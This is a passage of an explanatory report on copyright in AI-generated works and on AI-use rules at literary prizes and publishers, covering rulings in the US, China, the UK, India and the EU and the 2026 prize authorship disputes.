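The Office limited its conclusion about prompts to the technology of the time. It said that "a different conclusion may be called for" if prompts came to control the expression closely, without the system filling in the gaps. In a footnote to its brief against Allen, it similarly said that the case does not concern models released since early 2025 that let people edit an image step by step in plain English.

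Those models weaken the Office's best argument. A user can now tell the system to make the cat Siamese, cross its legs and remove the human hand, and the rest of the picture stays mostly the same. Later instructions build on earlier ones, which the Office said did not happen with Allen's 624 prompts. After sixty edits, a person may have decided most of what a viewer notices.

The Office's own reasoning makes it doubtful that this would be enough. In the same brief, it argues that even detailed directions to another person don't make someone an author, and it relies on the rule in *Andrien* that whoever carries out the directions must add nothing beyond mechanical transcription. A system that draws a Siamese cat on request still determines how every hair looks. If the Office applies the *Andrien* rule to AI systems, following a prompt closely will never be enough, and the possibility its report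 left open will mean very little. If it asks only whether the person decided the important elements, many users already qualify as authors. Some Chinese courts have taken this more generous view. The Office will have to choose between these standards, but *Allen* is unlikely to force the choice because the software in that case is so old.

Better systems also fill in more for the user. Some rewrite a prompt internally before acting on it. The Copyright Office regards this as even clearer evidence that the user lacks control, according to a passage quoted in Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025). A company that improves its product by expanding a six-word request into a detailed description may be weakening its customers' copyright claims to the result.

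AI agents can carry out a long project from a single instruction, so someone who asks for an illustrated children's book about a lighthouse may get a finished one without having chosen a sentence or a picture. An agent can also do the kind of selecting and arranging that gave Kashtanova a valid claim to "Zarya of the Dawn". As systems improve, careful users may gain stronger claims, while casual users may lose the thin ones they have. The contribution rule can apply to both groups because it depends on what the person decided. Proving those decisions is harder, so an artist who wants protection would be wise to keep the editing history.

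### Code that nobody typed

AI agents already write most of the code at some companies. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code contributions in September 2026, Infobae reported that October. The company's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. American law protects computer programs as literary works, so the Office's test applies to them as it does to novels.

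The nearest precedent is unfavorable to software companies. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), which the Copyright Office cites against Allen, a company's representative had told a team of programmers what tasks the software should perform and how it should sort data. The court held that she was not an author, since she had only described the programs her employer wanted and had done none of the coding. An engineer who tells Claude what a function should do is in much the same position, although the engineer knows how to program. The human programmers in *S.O.S.* could at least be authors, whereas code written by Claude may have no author, and the rule on works made for hire won't help the employer, just as it didn't help Thaler.

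The 90 per cent figure measures who produced the code and gives little indication of how much the engineers decided, so it does not mean that 90 per cent of Anthropic's software lacks copyright. A person who designs the overall structure, divides it into modules and rewrites the weak parts may have a claim to the arrangement and the revisions, as Kashtanova did with the comic. Reviewing code and approving it unchanged adds nothing to that claim, because the Office rejected this adoption argument in Allen's case.

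More detailed instructions also do less to support a programmer's copyright claim than an illustrator's, because copyright doesn't cover a program's methods, or code whose form is dictated by what it has to do. If an engineer specifies a function so tightly that there is only one sensible way to write it, the code contains little protectable expression, whoever wrote it. If the engineer leaves room for several good versions, Claude chooses between them.

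A company whose code is not protected by copyright can still keep it secret, bind employees and customers by contract, and patent any inventions it contains. These defences work badly once the code is public. After a leak, a company normally relies on copyright to demand that strangers take down their copies. Open-source developers are more exposed because they publish everything. Many use licences that let anyone reuse the code on condition that they share their changes, and developers enforce that condition mainly through the threat of a copyright suit. If an AI system wrote most of a project, a company might be able to ignore the licence with little legal risk.

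The Office cannot easily tell at registration how much of a program a person wrote. Applicants usually submit only the first and last 25 pages of source code, which may not show who wrote them. A defendant in an infringement suit would learn far more from the dated record programmers keep of every change to their code, where some coding agents add their own names. An exaggerated claim of human authorship should therefore be much easier to expose in software than in a picture like Allen's.

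## Copyright in AI-generated works outside the United States

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a user named Li, who had generated four images with AI and kept the fourth. It held that Li was the picture's author because Li had chosen the prompts and settings. The US Copyright Office, by contrast, refused to register Jason Allen's picture even though he had written at least 624 prompts. Britain and India go further than the Chinese ruling, with statutes that can give a work an author even if no person shaped its expression. Courts in the European Union have so far stayed closer to the American position.

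### China and the record of how a picture came about

Li used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own computers, to make a photographic close-up of a young woman at dusk. Li typed keywords for her face, the light and the type of film, and a much longer list of things to keep out of the picture, such as missing fingers. Nearly all of the second list was copied from an online forum. *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image for the first time* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024) counts over 150 prompts, which must include the copied keywords. Li then made three more images, first reducing the influence of an add-on model, then changing the random starting number by one, and finally adding a few words about pose and gaze. Liu, a blogger, used the fourth image to illustrate a poem.

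The court accepted that the software had drawn the lines and colours. It found Li's authorship in the choice and order of the keywords, the settings, and the selection of the image that matched the original idea. At the trial, Li changed a few words and settings and got different pictures, which the judges took as a sign that the result reflected personal choices. This is weak evidence, because changing the random starting number by one also changes the picture in ways nobody can predict.

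The judges also considered the comparison with commissioning a painting, which the US Copyright Office uses against Allen. They agreed that the painter is normally the creator, because painters have free will and add their own judgment. Current AI models have no free will, so in the judges' view all the intellectual input came from Li. That doesn't quite follow. If a customer contributes too little to be the author of a human painter's work, replacing the painter with software doesn't increase that contribution, and American law accepts that a picture may have no author.

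Li won an apology and 500 yuan, about $70, according to ciplawyer.cn (2023). The law firm CMS notes in *China* that the court also expected Li to label the picture with the AI model used.

Chinese courts have since refused several claims, but they still ask whether a person supplied original intellectual input. The results differ mainly because only some claimants could prove that they had changed and refined their images. In March 2025 a court in Changshu protected a picture of half a heart on a city waterfront, which its maker had generated with Midjourney and then edited in Photoshop (National Law Review, *Chinese Court Again Rules AI-Generated Images Are Eligible for Copyright Protection*, 2025).

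In the same month, a court in Zhangjiagang reached the opposite result and denied copyright protection to AI-generated images. A designer had used Midjourney to make three images of butterfly-shaped children's chairs and posted them with her prompt to attract manufacturers. After talks with her failed, several companies used similar prompts to develop and sell their own version. She sued for 200,000 yuan and lost. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that her images were first results that she had not changed. The court wanted records of how she had refined prompts or adjusted settings. It also held against her the fact that almost identical prompts no longer produced the same chairs.

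The point about reproducing the chairs is hard to defend. Stable Diffusion returns the same picture for the same model, settings and starting number, so Li could repeat the process on video, while Midjourney's users can't count on getting the same picture twice. That difference between the products has little to do with creativity, and a street photographer could not reproduce a picture either.

A court has a better reason to refuse a claim when the creator lacks records. In a case the Beijing Internet Court announced in September 2025, a creator named Zhou could not produce the original prompts for a picture of a crystal cat pendant. Zhou had the software describe the finished picture and offered the result as a reconstruction. Li's reconstruction, by contrast, had started from the prompts and settings. The court rejected Zhou's reconstruction and an appeal failed, as China IP Law Update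 reports in *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*. Judge Wang Yanjie advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches and records of what they selected and changed.

A person can therefore gain copyright in a picture by writing good prompts, but a Shanghai court has refused copyright in the prompts themselves. The claimant had written six sets of prompts for images of jellyfish, mushrooms and other subjects in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha, according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026). The ruling is easier to reconcile with the American view that prompts mostly convey ideas than with *Li v. Liu*.

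Penalties for copying AI-generated works can be heavier than 500 yuan. A criminal court in Guangzhou gave two people suspended prison sentences for copying and reselling more than 1,700 short dramas made with AI tools. The court held that the dramas were original because their creators had supplied scripts, plot outlines and detailed prompts, according to Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying*.

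In its guidance on AI disputes of 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright. It cited significant disagreement during the drafting, as Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. Until the Supreme People's Court decides, claimants depend on the local court's view.

### The United Kingdom's authors by arrangement

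The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works, which it defines as works generated by a computer "in circumstances such that there is no human author". Section 9(3) treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. With a general-purpose AI system, that will usually be the person who typed the prompt, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The copyright lasts 50 years from the work's creation.

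However, the section applies only to original works. British judges now define an original work as its author's own intellectual creation, showing creative choices and a personal touch, a test they took from EU law after the 1988 Act. A work without a human author has nobody to make those choices, so on a literal reading no such work could qualify for protection under the section. The government doubts that a court would read it that way, because Parliament clearly meant the section to have some effect, but no judge has yet explained how a wholly machine-made work could be original.

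The government consulted the public on the section from December 2024 to February 2025. Fewer than half of the 11,520 respondents answered this part, and 78 per cent of those who answered it in the online survey opposed keeping the protection. That percentage is a poor guide to general opinion because many people sent versions of template letters from the creative industries. AI companies' lack of interest is more informative, because they had the most obvious reason to defend the section. OpenAI said that its removal would not affect the company.

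In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the protection while continuing to monitor its use for evidence of its value. The section remains law until Parliament repeals it. After repeal, AI-assisted works would keep ordinary copyright, and much AI-generated material would keep some protection, because British law separately protects sound recordings, films and broadcasts even if no one was creative in making them. A recording of birdsong qualifies, and so does a recording of a song that an AI system composed and performed. The producer could stop others from copying the recording but not from performing the tune. Repeal would mostly affect text and still images.

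### India's search for the person behind the picture

India added a similar provision in 1994. Under section 2(d)(vi) of its Copyright Act, the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". The Copyright Office first had difficulty applying this definition to a picture it had registered with an AI painting app, Raghav, as co-author. It later sent a withdrawal notice to the applicant, lawyer Ankit Sahni, who replied that the Office had no power to review its own decisions, according to Managing IP's *Indian Copyright Office issues withdrawal notice to AI co-author*.

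Sahni later represented Stephen Thaler, who applied to the Indian Copyright Office in May 2022 to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", the picture he failed to register in the United States. Thaler named his AI system DABUS as the author and himself as the owner. Four years later the Delhi High Court told the Office to decide, preferably within eight weeks (Bar and Bench, *Can AI artwork get copyright*). The Office rejected the application on 31 August but accepted much of the case for protecting the picture (*Copyright Office Order*, 2026).

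The Registrar, Unnat Pandit, considered originality separately from authorship. Indian law requires a minimal degree of creativity, and he found it in the picture's arrangement of colours and forms, which nobody had fixed in advance and did not appear to copy any earlier work. He rejected his own Office's objection that neural networks only complete statistical patterns, because how the picture was made does not settle whether it is original. British judges could avoid the contradiction in section 9(3) in the same way, by looking for creativity in the finished work. But Pandit also relied on the fact that a person had chosen the inputs and started the process.

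Thaler argued that DABUS was the immediate cause of the picture and that he was only an "upstream" cause. Pandit answered that Parliament had chosen the word "person", which excludes software, and that authorship under the Act depends on who was responsible for the work's origin, regardless of who or what carried out the last step. Pandit concluded that Thaler was the author because he had built and configured DABUS, trained it on his own photographs and on thesaurus entries he had selected, written descriptions linking the words to the pictures, and set it running. Pandit cited *Burrow-Giles* to support treating the author as the "effective cause" of a work, although the US Copyright Office cites the same case against Allen.

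Pandit invited Thaler to name himself as the author, but Thaler would do so only if the register also recognized DABUS as the picture's generator. His application failed because DABUS, if it were the author, would also be the first owner, and it could not sign the written document that Indian law requires for a transfer to Thaler. Pandit left him free to pursue the claim on a proper basis. Abbott, who again appeared for Thaler, welcomed the ruling in a University of Surrey press release as an important decision on AI-generated works.

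Indian law therefore has a status rule as strict as the American one but a much weaker contribution rule, though it is unclear how weak. Pandit said that owning or designing a system does not make someone the author of everything it produces, because the person's acts must be connected to the particular work. He also confined his decision to Thaler's facts, which are unusual because few people build an image generator and train it on their own photographs. Patel (2026), in *India's DABUS copyright test may not work for everyday AI users*, warns that people who only prompt, select or edit have less certainty. They still look like better candidates for authorship than the software company, which knows nothing about the individual picture.

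More autonomous systems will make the connection between a person and the work harder to find. Pandit noted that DABUS did not choose its purpose, its training or its inputs, and did not decide that the picture should exist. An AI agent that picks its own projects may do some of those things. It would still not be a legal person, so an Indian court would have to treat an operator who never thought of the work as its author, or accept that nobody caused the work to be created within the meaning of the Act.

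### The European Union and three logos in Munich

The European Union has no special rule for works without a human author. Its Court of Justice has held that copyright protects an author's "own intellectual creation", which must reflect the author's personality through free and creative choices, not choices dictated by technical needs or rules.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025 (Hogan Lovells, 2025), added the word "human" to the statutory definition of protected works. It also confirms that works made with AI tools qualify for protection if they result from the author's "intellectual effort", as Wolters Kluwer's *New Italian Law on AI* translates the phrase. The European Audiovisual Observatory's translation, "intellectual work", is safer because effort does not qualify a work for protection under the EU standard. Neither version specifies how much the author must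 contribute, so the law changes little in practice.

A German case shows more clearly what the standard demands. In *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), the Munich local court (AG München) refused copyright protection for three AI-generated logos. Two acquaintances had argued about whether AI output could have copyright. One of them generated the logos and warned the other that he risked a lawsuit if he used them, but the other put them on his website anyway. The judge suspected that the two wanted the court to settle their argument, but still ruled on the case.

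The court found no creative decision in a two-line prompt that had produced an image of a laptop with a law book floating in front of it. The claimant had tested a 1,700-character prompt for another image, of an envelope in front of a columned building. In it, he or she instructed the system to show "clear evidence of creative interpretation" and to add other colours "if you deem them a good fit". The court compared this prompt to a written brief for a human designer.

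The claimant had a stronger case for the third logo, a handshake combined with a bell. He chose one of four proposals and refined it over several rounds. He compared himself to a sculptor who checks the statue after each cut. But he asked for hands that were "a bit more filigree" and a bell that looked "more artistic", and he had to ask the system to correct a finger of the wrong colour. The court held that numerous instructions are not enough if they leave the design decisions to the AI. The creative elements in the prompts must dominate the output so clearly that the whole can count as the user's own creation.

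Li would have struggled to meet that standard. Li used keywords to set the light, the pose and the photographic style, which is more than the Munich claimant did, but the software still determined most of what a viewer sees. The Munich judgment comes from the lowest level of the German courts and doesn't bind other judges. It also concerned rather vague prompts, so a user who specified an image's layout in detail might do better.

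### One picture made with 20 prompts

Suppose someone uses an online image generator to make a picture of a heron on a frozen canal. The first prompt is general, and later ones specify the viewpoint, the evening light, the boats and the angle of the bird's neck. The user keeps the twentieth image without editing it.

| Where | Likely result | What could change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | No copyright | A court ruling for Allen, or a tool that lets the user control each detail |
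| China | Probably copyright for the user | No saved prompts, or a judge who sees too little human input |
| United Kingdom | Probably copyright for the user, for at least 50 years | Repeal of section 9(3), after which the user's own creative choices would have to be sufficient |
| India | Unsettled, with the user as the likeliest author | A decision about someone who only wrote prompts |
| European Union | Probably no copyright | Prompts specific enough to dominate the image |

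If the user had typed "heron on a frozen canal" 20 times and kept the best result, the claim would probably fail in China too. It would survive in Britain if a judge found a way around the originality problem, because section 9(3) requires only that the claimant made the arrangements for creating the work, not that they made creative choices. Each country applies its own law to copying on its territory, so a company could print the heron the user actually made on calendars in Chicago without permission but lose a lawsuit for doing the same in Beijing.

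### Whether protection adds an incentive

In 1988, the British government wanted people to invest in AI "with confidence". It had in mind weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, which were expensive to produce and easy to copy. Without copyright, a copier could undercut whoever paid for the work. The current UK Government doubts that this problem still exists for wholly AI-generated works, because making another one costs so little. Other rights, such as the database right, now probably cover the weather data.

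Evidence in *Li v. Liu* illustrates how little copyright matters to the supply of cheap images. To show that Li's picture was worth very little, Liu produced an advertisement offering more than 12,000 AI-generated pictures of beautiful women for 9.9 yuan, less than a thousandth of a yuan each. Sellers were offering these pictures before any Chinese court had recognized copyright in such an image. The judges nevertheless reasoned that protection would encourage more people to create with the newest tools, without citing any evidence that users were holding back.

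No country has shown a measurable gain from protecting works without a human author. Britain's consultation produced minimal evidence that anyone relies on section 9(3) or that it affects creativity or innovation. Among those who answered a question about their own organisation, 41 per cent expected repeal to cause some harm, but they most often explained that it would cause confusion. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar provisions, which their courts have rarely applied.

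The British government also observes that the United States and China attract more AI investment without any such rule. This proves little, since investors care far more about capital, computing power and the size of the market. Britain's long experience is also weaker evidence than it seems, because for most of those years computers generated few works that anyone wanted to copy. The evidence is therefore weak on both sides, but a monopoly over copying restricts everyone else, so those who want one should have to show that it has a benefit.

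Repealing protection for AI-generated works would shield human artists from competition less than many respondents in Britain hoped. The images would stay on the market and become free to copy, which could make them more attractive to a buyer who just needs an illustration. Repeal would help artists mainly with customers who need exclusive rights, such as a games company that wants to stop rivals from using its characters.

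The incentive argument is strongest for projects that cost a lot to generate. A studio might spend heavily on computing for an animated series and see it copied within a day. Most such projects involve a human script, selection and editing, which ordinary copyright already covers, as the Guangzhou court found with the short dramas. The argument therefore matters mainly for expensive works in which people made very few of the choices. AI agents may produce more of these works, although falling costs will weaken the case for protecting them.

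A short right would suit computer-generated works better than 50 years of copyright. Some respondents to the British consultation proposed terms of two to ten years, to match the modest effort involved. Since 2023, Ukraine has had a separate 25-year right for non-original material that a computer program generates without a person's direct involvement. Because this right does not require originality, it avoids the contradiction in the British Act. It is almost impossible to tell whether the right has encouraged anyone to produce more, since the war has affected investment in Ukraine far more than any copyright rule could.

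## Literary prizes and book publishers

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) issued two versions of its AI rules for the Nebula Awards on 19 December 2025. *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (SFWA, 2025) excluded works "wholly written" with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Finalists who had used an LLM in any other way had to disclose it, and voting members could decide whether it mattered. Members complained at once, and the board tightened both the exclusion and the disclosure rule within hours. *Amended Rules for the Nebula Awards* (Ristau, 2025), which was sent to members, excludes works that LLMs wrote "either wholly or partially". Authors must still disclose whether they used an LLM "at any point during the writing process", and disclosing such use now disqualifies them.

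The first version of the Nebula rules required disclosure but set only a very weak requirement for human contribution. Sanford (2025), in *SFWA changes Nebula Award rules to allow partial LLM usage*, pointed out that someone could generate an entire story, change a few words and become eligible. He also thought voters would decide too late, because an AI-assisted finalist would by then have taken a place on the ballot from someone who had written every word. He didn't expect this to happen, since he considered LLMs too poor at "true creation" to reach the ballot. His objection was therefore about whom the award should honour, and it becomes more pressing as AI writing improves.

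The second version drew the opposite complaint. Friedman (2025), in *Nebula Awards Prohibit LLM Use at Any Point During the Writing Process*, calls such policies "punitive transparency" because they encourage writers to lie if they think they won't be caught. She quotes Kevin McLaughlin, president of the authors' group NINC, who called the rule "purely performative". He said writers had already sold AI-drafted novels to traditional publishers without telling them, and were unlikely to tell SFWA.

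A clear rule changes what honest writers do. McLaughlin is right that it will not stop a determined liar, but most writers are not determined liars. The rule also gives the board a simple ground for withdrawing an award later, because it is easier to judge whether a declaration was false than whether an author relied too much on AI.

### What counts as using AI

SFWA's rule depends on the word "used", which is hard to apply to modern software. Bernoff notes in *Moral panic over AI at the Nebula Awards* that Google Search, Microsoft Word and Grammarly all have AI built in. A novelist who looks up the boiling point of mercury may get an AI summary without asking for one, and a reader who commented on Sanford's column wondered whether that would disqualify a nominee.

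The board apologised on 22 December for making things worse and opened a survey, which had received 1,930 responses by 9 February 2026. SFWA's *Advocacy Corner* (2026) then explained the rule with examples. Authors lose eligibility if they use generative AI to draft any language, paste its text into a draft, or ask it to rewrite a passage or make its tone more aggressive. They may generally use spellcheckers, rule-based editing tools and database searches.

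This is sensible, but the rule covers the whole writing process, while the examples of disqualifying use all concern the text itself and omit the cases writers are most likely to worry about. Someone who asks a chatbot how far a horse can travel in a day, or which of two endings is less predictable, has broken the rule as written, but the examples don't show whether SFWA would object. Editing software is also hard to classify, because the same menu may offer both a rule-based correction and an LLM's rewrite of the sentence.

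In an open letter that Friedman quotes, the writer Erin Underwood argued that some uses of AI should not affect eligibility and others should determine it. *My Open Letter to That Open Letter About AI* (2025), on the blog Terribleminds, replied that such reasonable-sounding questions are usually a way to sneak in many more exceptions. It is fair to worry that rules erode this way, but SFWA had to make exceptions anyway, and its members are better off with a published list of them than having to guess.

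Some of the support for a strict rule comes from objections to how LLMs are built and the harm they do, rather than from concerns about authorship. One position in SFWA's survey was that writers cannot use LLMs ethically, because companies built them through piracy and they harm the environment and marginalised people. SFWA's president, Kate Ristau, likewise wrote in *Updates from the Board on AI* (2026) that writers' work was being "stolen, plagiarized, and degraded". For members who think this way, the Nebula rule works as a boycott. Improvements in AI writing would give them no reason to relax it, though some might if developers paid for the books they train on.

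SFWA accepts that it can't always tell whether someone used an LLM, and says it supports authors' good faith statements. In practice, then, the penalty will fall mainly on people who admit using one. Disputes go to the awards commissioner, then to a rules committee and finally to the board.

### Rie Kudan and the prizes that allow AI

Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, Japan's best-known award for new writers, in January 2024 for a novel set in a Tokyo where people use generative AI everywhere. In her acceptance speech, she said that probably about 5 per cent of the text came directly from AI (The Japan Times, 2024). After the remark spread around the world, she explained that she had used the AI text only for a chatbot's replies in the story, and that it "barely makes up a whole page" (AI Business, *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel*).

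Kudan kept the prize. The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Author Who Won Award Using 2% ChatGPT* reports that, according to her publisher, the judges said AI use had not been an issue in their evaluation. The AI text does not seem to have harmed anyone. A novelist who needs the flat, helpful voice of a chatbot can imitate it or quote it, and quoting it is arguably more accurate. Kudan later accepted an advertising company's challenge to publish a short story that was 95 per cent written by ChatGPT, and said so openly.

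Her case also suggests that a numerical limit would work badly. Kudan first put the share at 5 per cent, and later reports put it below 2 per cent. Yu, in *Award-Winning AI Literature*, gives a figure of one page out of 143, or 0.7 per cent. If an author who apparently did not wish to mislead anyone can be wrong by a factor of seven about a small and clearly separate part of her own book, compliance with a limit of, say, 3 per cent would depend mostly on how authors count.

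Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, for short stories, has allowed AI for years. Its organisers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries to the latest round (23 per cent) as partly AI-created, and three of the four winners in the general division had used AI somewhere in the process. According to Yu, the grand prize winner had apparently used AI only to invent the name of a disease, while another winner, En Shijima, said that working with AI felt more like choosing than writing. Readers who see both stories labelled as partly AI-created learn almost nothing about who wrote the sentences, so a disclosure rule needs to require authors to state what the AI did as well as whether they used it.

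### Two New Zealand books with AI covers

The Ockham New Zealand Book Awards went further than SFWA by applying a human-authorship rule to book covers. Their 2026 entry criteria required judges to consider each book as a whole, including the jacket, and excluded works with AI-generated illustrations or AI-authored content. In November 2025 the organisers removed Stephanie Johnson's *Obligate Carnivore* and Elizabeth Smither's *Angel Train* from contention for the NZ$65,000 fiction prize. A bookseller had suspected that AI made the covers, and Quentin Wilson, who published both books, confirmed it. RNZ's *Top writers ruled out of NZ book awards due to AI covers* has the fullest account.

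Nobody suggested that either author had used AI to write. Johnson's only contribution to her cover was to suggest a "wicked-looking cat with fake teeth". Taipei Times (2025) reported Wilson's objection that the organisers had changed the guidelines in August, when every competing book would already have had a cover.

On 5 December the organisers let both books back in. They stood by the rule but accepted that two fine authors had suffered "collateral damage", according to the New Zealand Society of Authors' *Book Awards Trust relaxes ruling on AI covers for 2026 awards* (2025). Wilson had told them that he had not fully engaged with the new rules, or fully understood at the time of entry that AI had made the covers. Three other publishers had read the rules and told the organisers about their own AI covers, but they got a chance to resubmit only after this exception was made. Neither Johnson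 nor Smither is on the longlist in RNZ's *Ockham Book Awards 2026 longlist revealed* (2026).

The rule's aim of protecting the work of illustrators and designers was respectable, but a fiction prize is a poor way to pursue it, because the writer who loses the prize money usually didn't commission the cover. New Zealand has separate awards for book design, where the same rule would penalise the people who chose the cover.

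### The accusations of 2026

The prize disputes of 2026 were about whether writers who denied using AI were telling the truth. The best known began in May, when the magazine *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, a free competition with more than 7,800 entrants. A writer named Nabeel Qureshi posted that "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian Jamir Nazir, was full of patterns typical of ChatGPT. Someone then ran the story through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which classed all of it as AI-generated, according to the company's *AI Is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction* (2026). Nazir insisted that the story was his own.

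*Granta* asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude about the story, and Claude answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). This answer was close to worthless as evidence, because a general chatbot will give a confident opinion on almost any passage and nobody had measured how often such opinions are right.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, refused to use AI detectors. It said in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) that giving unpublished work to an AI checker raised problems of consent and ownership, and that until a reliable method existed it "must operate on the principle of trust". It then spent a month interviewing the regional winners and examining their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026), Farook announced on 22 June that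 the Foundation was satisfied that no winner had used AI to write a story. Eight days later Nazir won the overall prize (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). According to Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026), *Granta* ended its fourteen-year role as the winners' publisher.

The Foundation has a good reason to avoid using detectors on the thousands of entries that are never published, but that reason is much weaker for the five stories *Granta* had already published. The Foundation could have run those stories through several detectors and weighed the results against the drafts, with the writers' permission.

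A similar dispute reached the Caine Prize for African Writing in October. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had classed all of "The Blue Fighter", by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza, as AI-generated, except for a few lines quoted from someone else's poem. Kundizeza said that the story came from his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic turmoil. According to the Caine Prize's *Press*, the trustees opened a review on 11 October and confirmed the award a month later. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that they relied on interviews and an analysis of the metadata in his drafts. In future, publishers who submit stories and all shortlisted writers will have to sign AI declarations.

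In Quebec, the same kind of evidence counted against a writer. Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* had won a prize from the French bookseller Fnac, but was removed from the longlist for the Goncourt, France's most famous literary award, after allegations of AI use. According to Yu's list, Orélien's publisher, Boréal, dropped him on 21 October after an outside review reportedly found traces of AI in the metadata of his working files. Orélien had denied that a machine wrote any sentence of the book, and Boréal said it still did not know how much AI he had used.

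Drafts and file histories record how someone worked, so they are better evidence than a detector's score, which only measures what the prose resembles. They are still imperfect, because a writer can type out a chatbot's story by hand and save it in stages. A trace of AI in a file may also come from a translation tool or a grammar checker, which is why Boréal could end a contract without being able to say what Orélien had done.

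Several of the accused came from countries where English or French is one of several languages, and some people on social media asked whether Black authors were being unfairly targeted. Kejera similarly complains that detectors are biased against "non-standard" English. The evidence discussed below supports this claim more for older detectors than for the one used in these disputes.

Some French organisers have instead created a prize for machine-made novels. Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, thinks this sends the wrong message while publishers are cutting ties with authors accused of using AI. But a separate prize may be useful, much as computer chess championships let programmers compete without passing off their programs' moves as their own. It won't stop people who want the prestige of claiming they wrote a novel alone, but it takes nothing away from writers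 who did.

### Publishers, labels and Amazon

Publishers have more to lose than prize juries because they have invested money in a book before anyone accuses its author. Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* before Hachette's British arm released it in autumn 2025, and Hachette's American imprint Orbit planned an edition for April 2026. Readers had complained about the prose for months, but Hachette withdrew the book only after the *New York Times* approached it with evidence of AI use, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). Hachette also discontinued the British edition. According to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*, the newspaper thought this was the first time a major publisher had pulled a commercial novel over evidence of AI use.

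Hachette said it had reviewed the text at length but never said what it found, and there is still no agreement about how the book was written (University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026)). Ballard told the *New York Times* that she had not used AI herself, but that an acquaintance she hired to edit the self-published version had. If so, she lost her American edition because of something a freelance editor did, and a declaration she signed in good faith would have been false.

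The timing suggests that Hachette cared more about its reputation than about authorship. It sold the book in Britain while readers were complaining, and acted when a newspaper was about to print the story. The Japanese publisher AlphaPolis also acted late. In 2025 it gave a web novel its grand prize for fantasy, and readers voted the novel their favourite. The author then said that AI had produced a large majority of the text, and AlphaPolis cancelled the print edition and manga adaptation, according to Yu. Readers had presumably enjoyed the book, so the cancellation can't have been about quality.

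Certification labels mark books that people wrote. Authors who want to use the Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark declare that their text qualifies and sign a trademark licence. The Guild does not examine manuscripts. If it learns that a declaration was false, it can withdraw the licence and enforce the trademark, which should deter an established novelist more than someone selling many books under different names.

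Britain has several such labels. The Society of Authors runs a scheme much like the Guild's, also based on the author's word. The publisher Faber printed a "Human Written" stamp on Sarah Hall's novel *Helm* in 2025. The company Books by People certifies publishing houses rather than individual authors, by reviewing their editorial practices and checking a sample of their books. This is the most demanding of these methods because someone other than the author does the checking. A publisher that has edited several drafts of a book also has good evidence of who wrote it.

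Amazon has the most influence over what reaches readers, and its rule is the least visible. Since September 2023, anyone who uploads a book to its self-publishing service has had to tell Amazon whether it contains AI-generated text, images or translations, even if a person edited them heavily afterwards. AI-assisted work needs no declaration. Amazon does not pass this information on to shoppers. Also in September 2023, it limited each account to three new titles a day, which may stop a program from uploading hundreds of books overnight but still allows more than a thousand a year.

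| Body | Who vouches for the work | Evidence | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nebula Awards | The author | The author's statement | Disqualification, with two levels of appeal |
| Commonwealth Short Story Prize | The author; the Foundation after a complaint | Statement, then drafts, notes and interviews | None imposed in 2026 |
| Caine Prize | The submitting publisher and the shortlisted writer | Declarations; draft metadata and interviews in the 2026 review | None imposed in 2026 |
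| Ockham Awards | The publisher | Entry form, with a tip-off in 2025 | Exclusion, reversed in 2025 |
| Hachette, for *Shy Girl* | The publisher | An internal review it has not published | Cancelled US edition, UK edition discontinued |
| Authors Guild label | The author | The author's statement | Loss of the mark |
| Amazon | Whoever uploads the book | A private declaration | Removal of the book or closure of the account |

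Nearly everything in the table relies on people telling the truth about how a book was written. This was tolerable when AI prose was too poor to win, because people gained little by lying. As AI prose improves, a label telling readers that a person wrote the book becomes more valuable, and people have more to gain by lying to get one.

### What blind readings mean for a prize

If a prize claims to reward the best writing, it should matter whether readers can find any difference in quality between human and AI writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, tested this in blind comparisons. Three leading AI systems and writers with graduate training each produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors.

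The trained readers strongly preferred human writing until the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of the author it had to imitate. The readers then favoured the AI by odds of about eight to one for fidelity to the author's style and nearly two to one for quality. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found a similar reversal. Its expert judges chose the human passage 83 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and the AI passage 62 per cent of the time afterwards.

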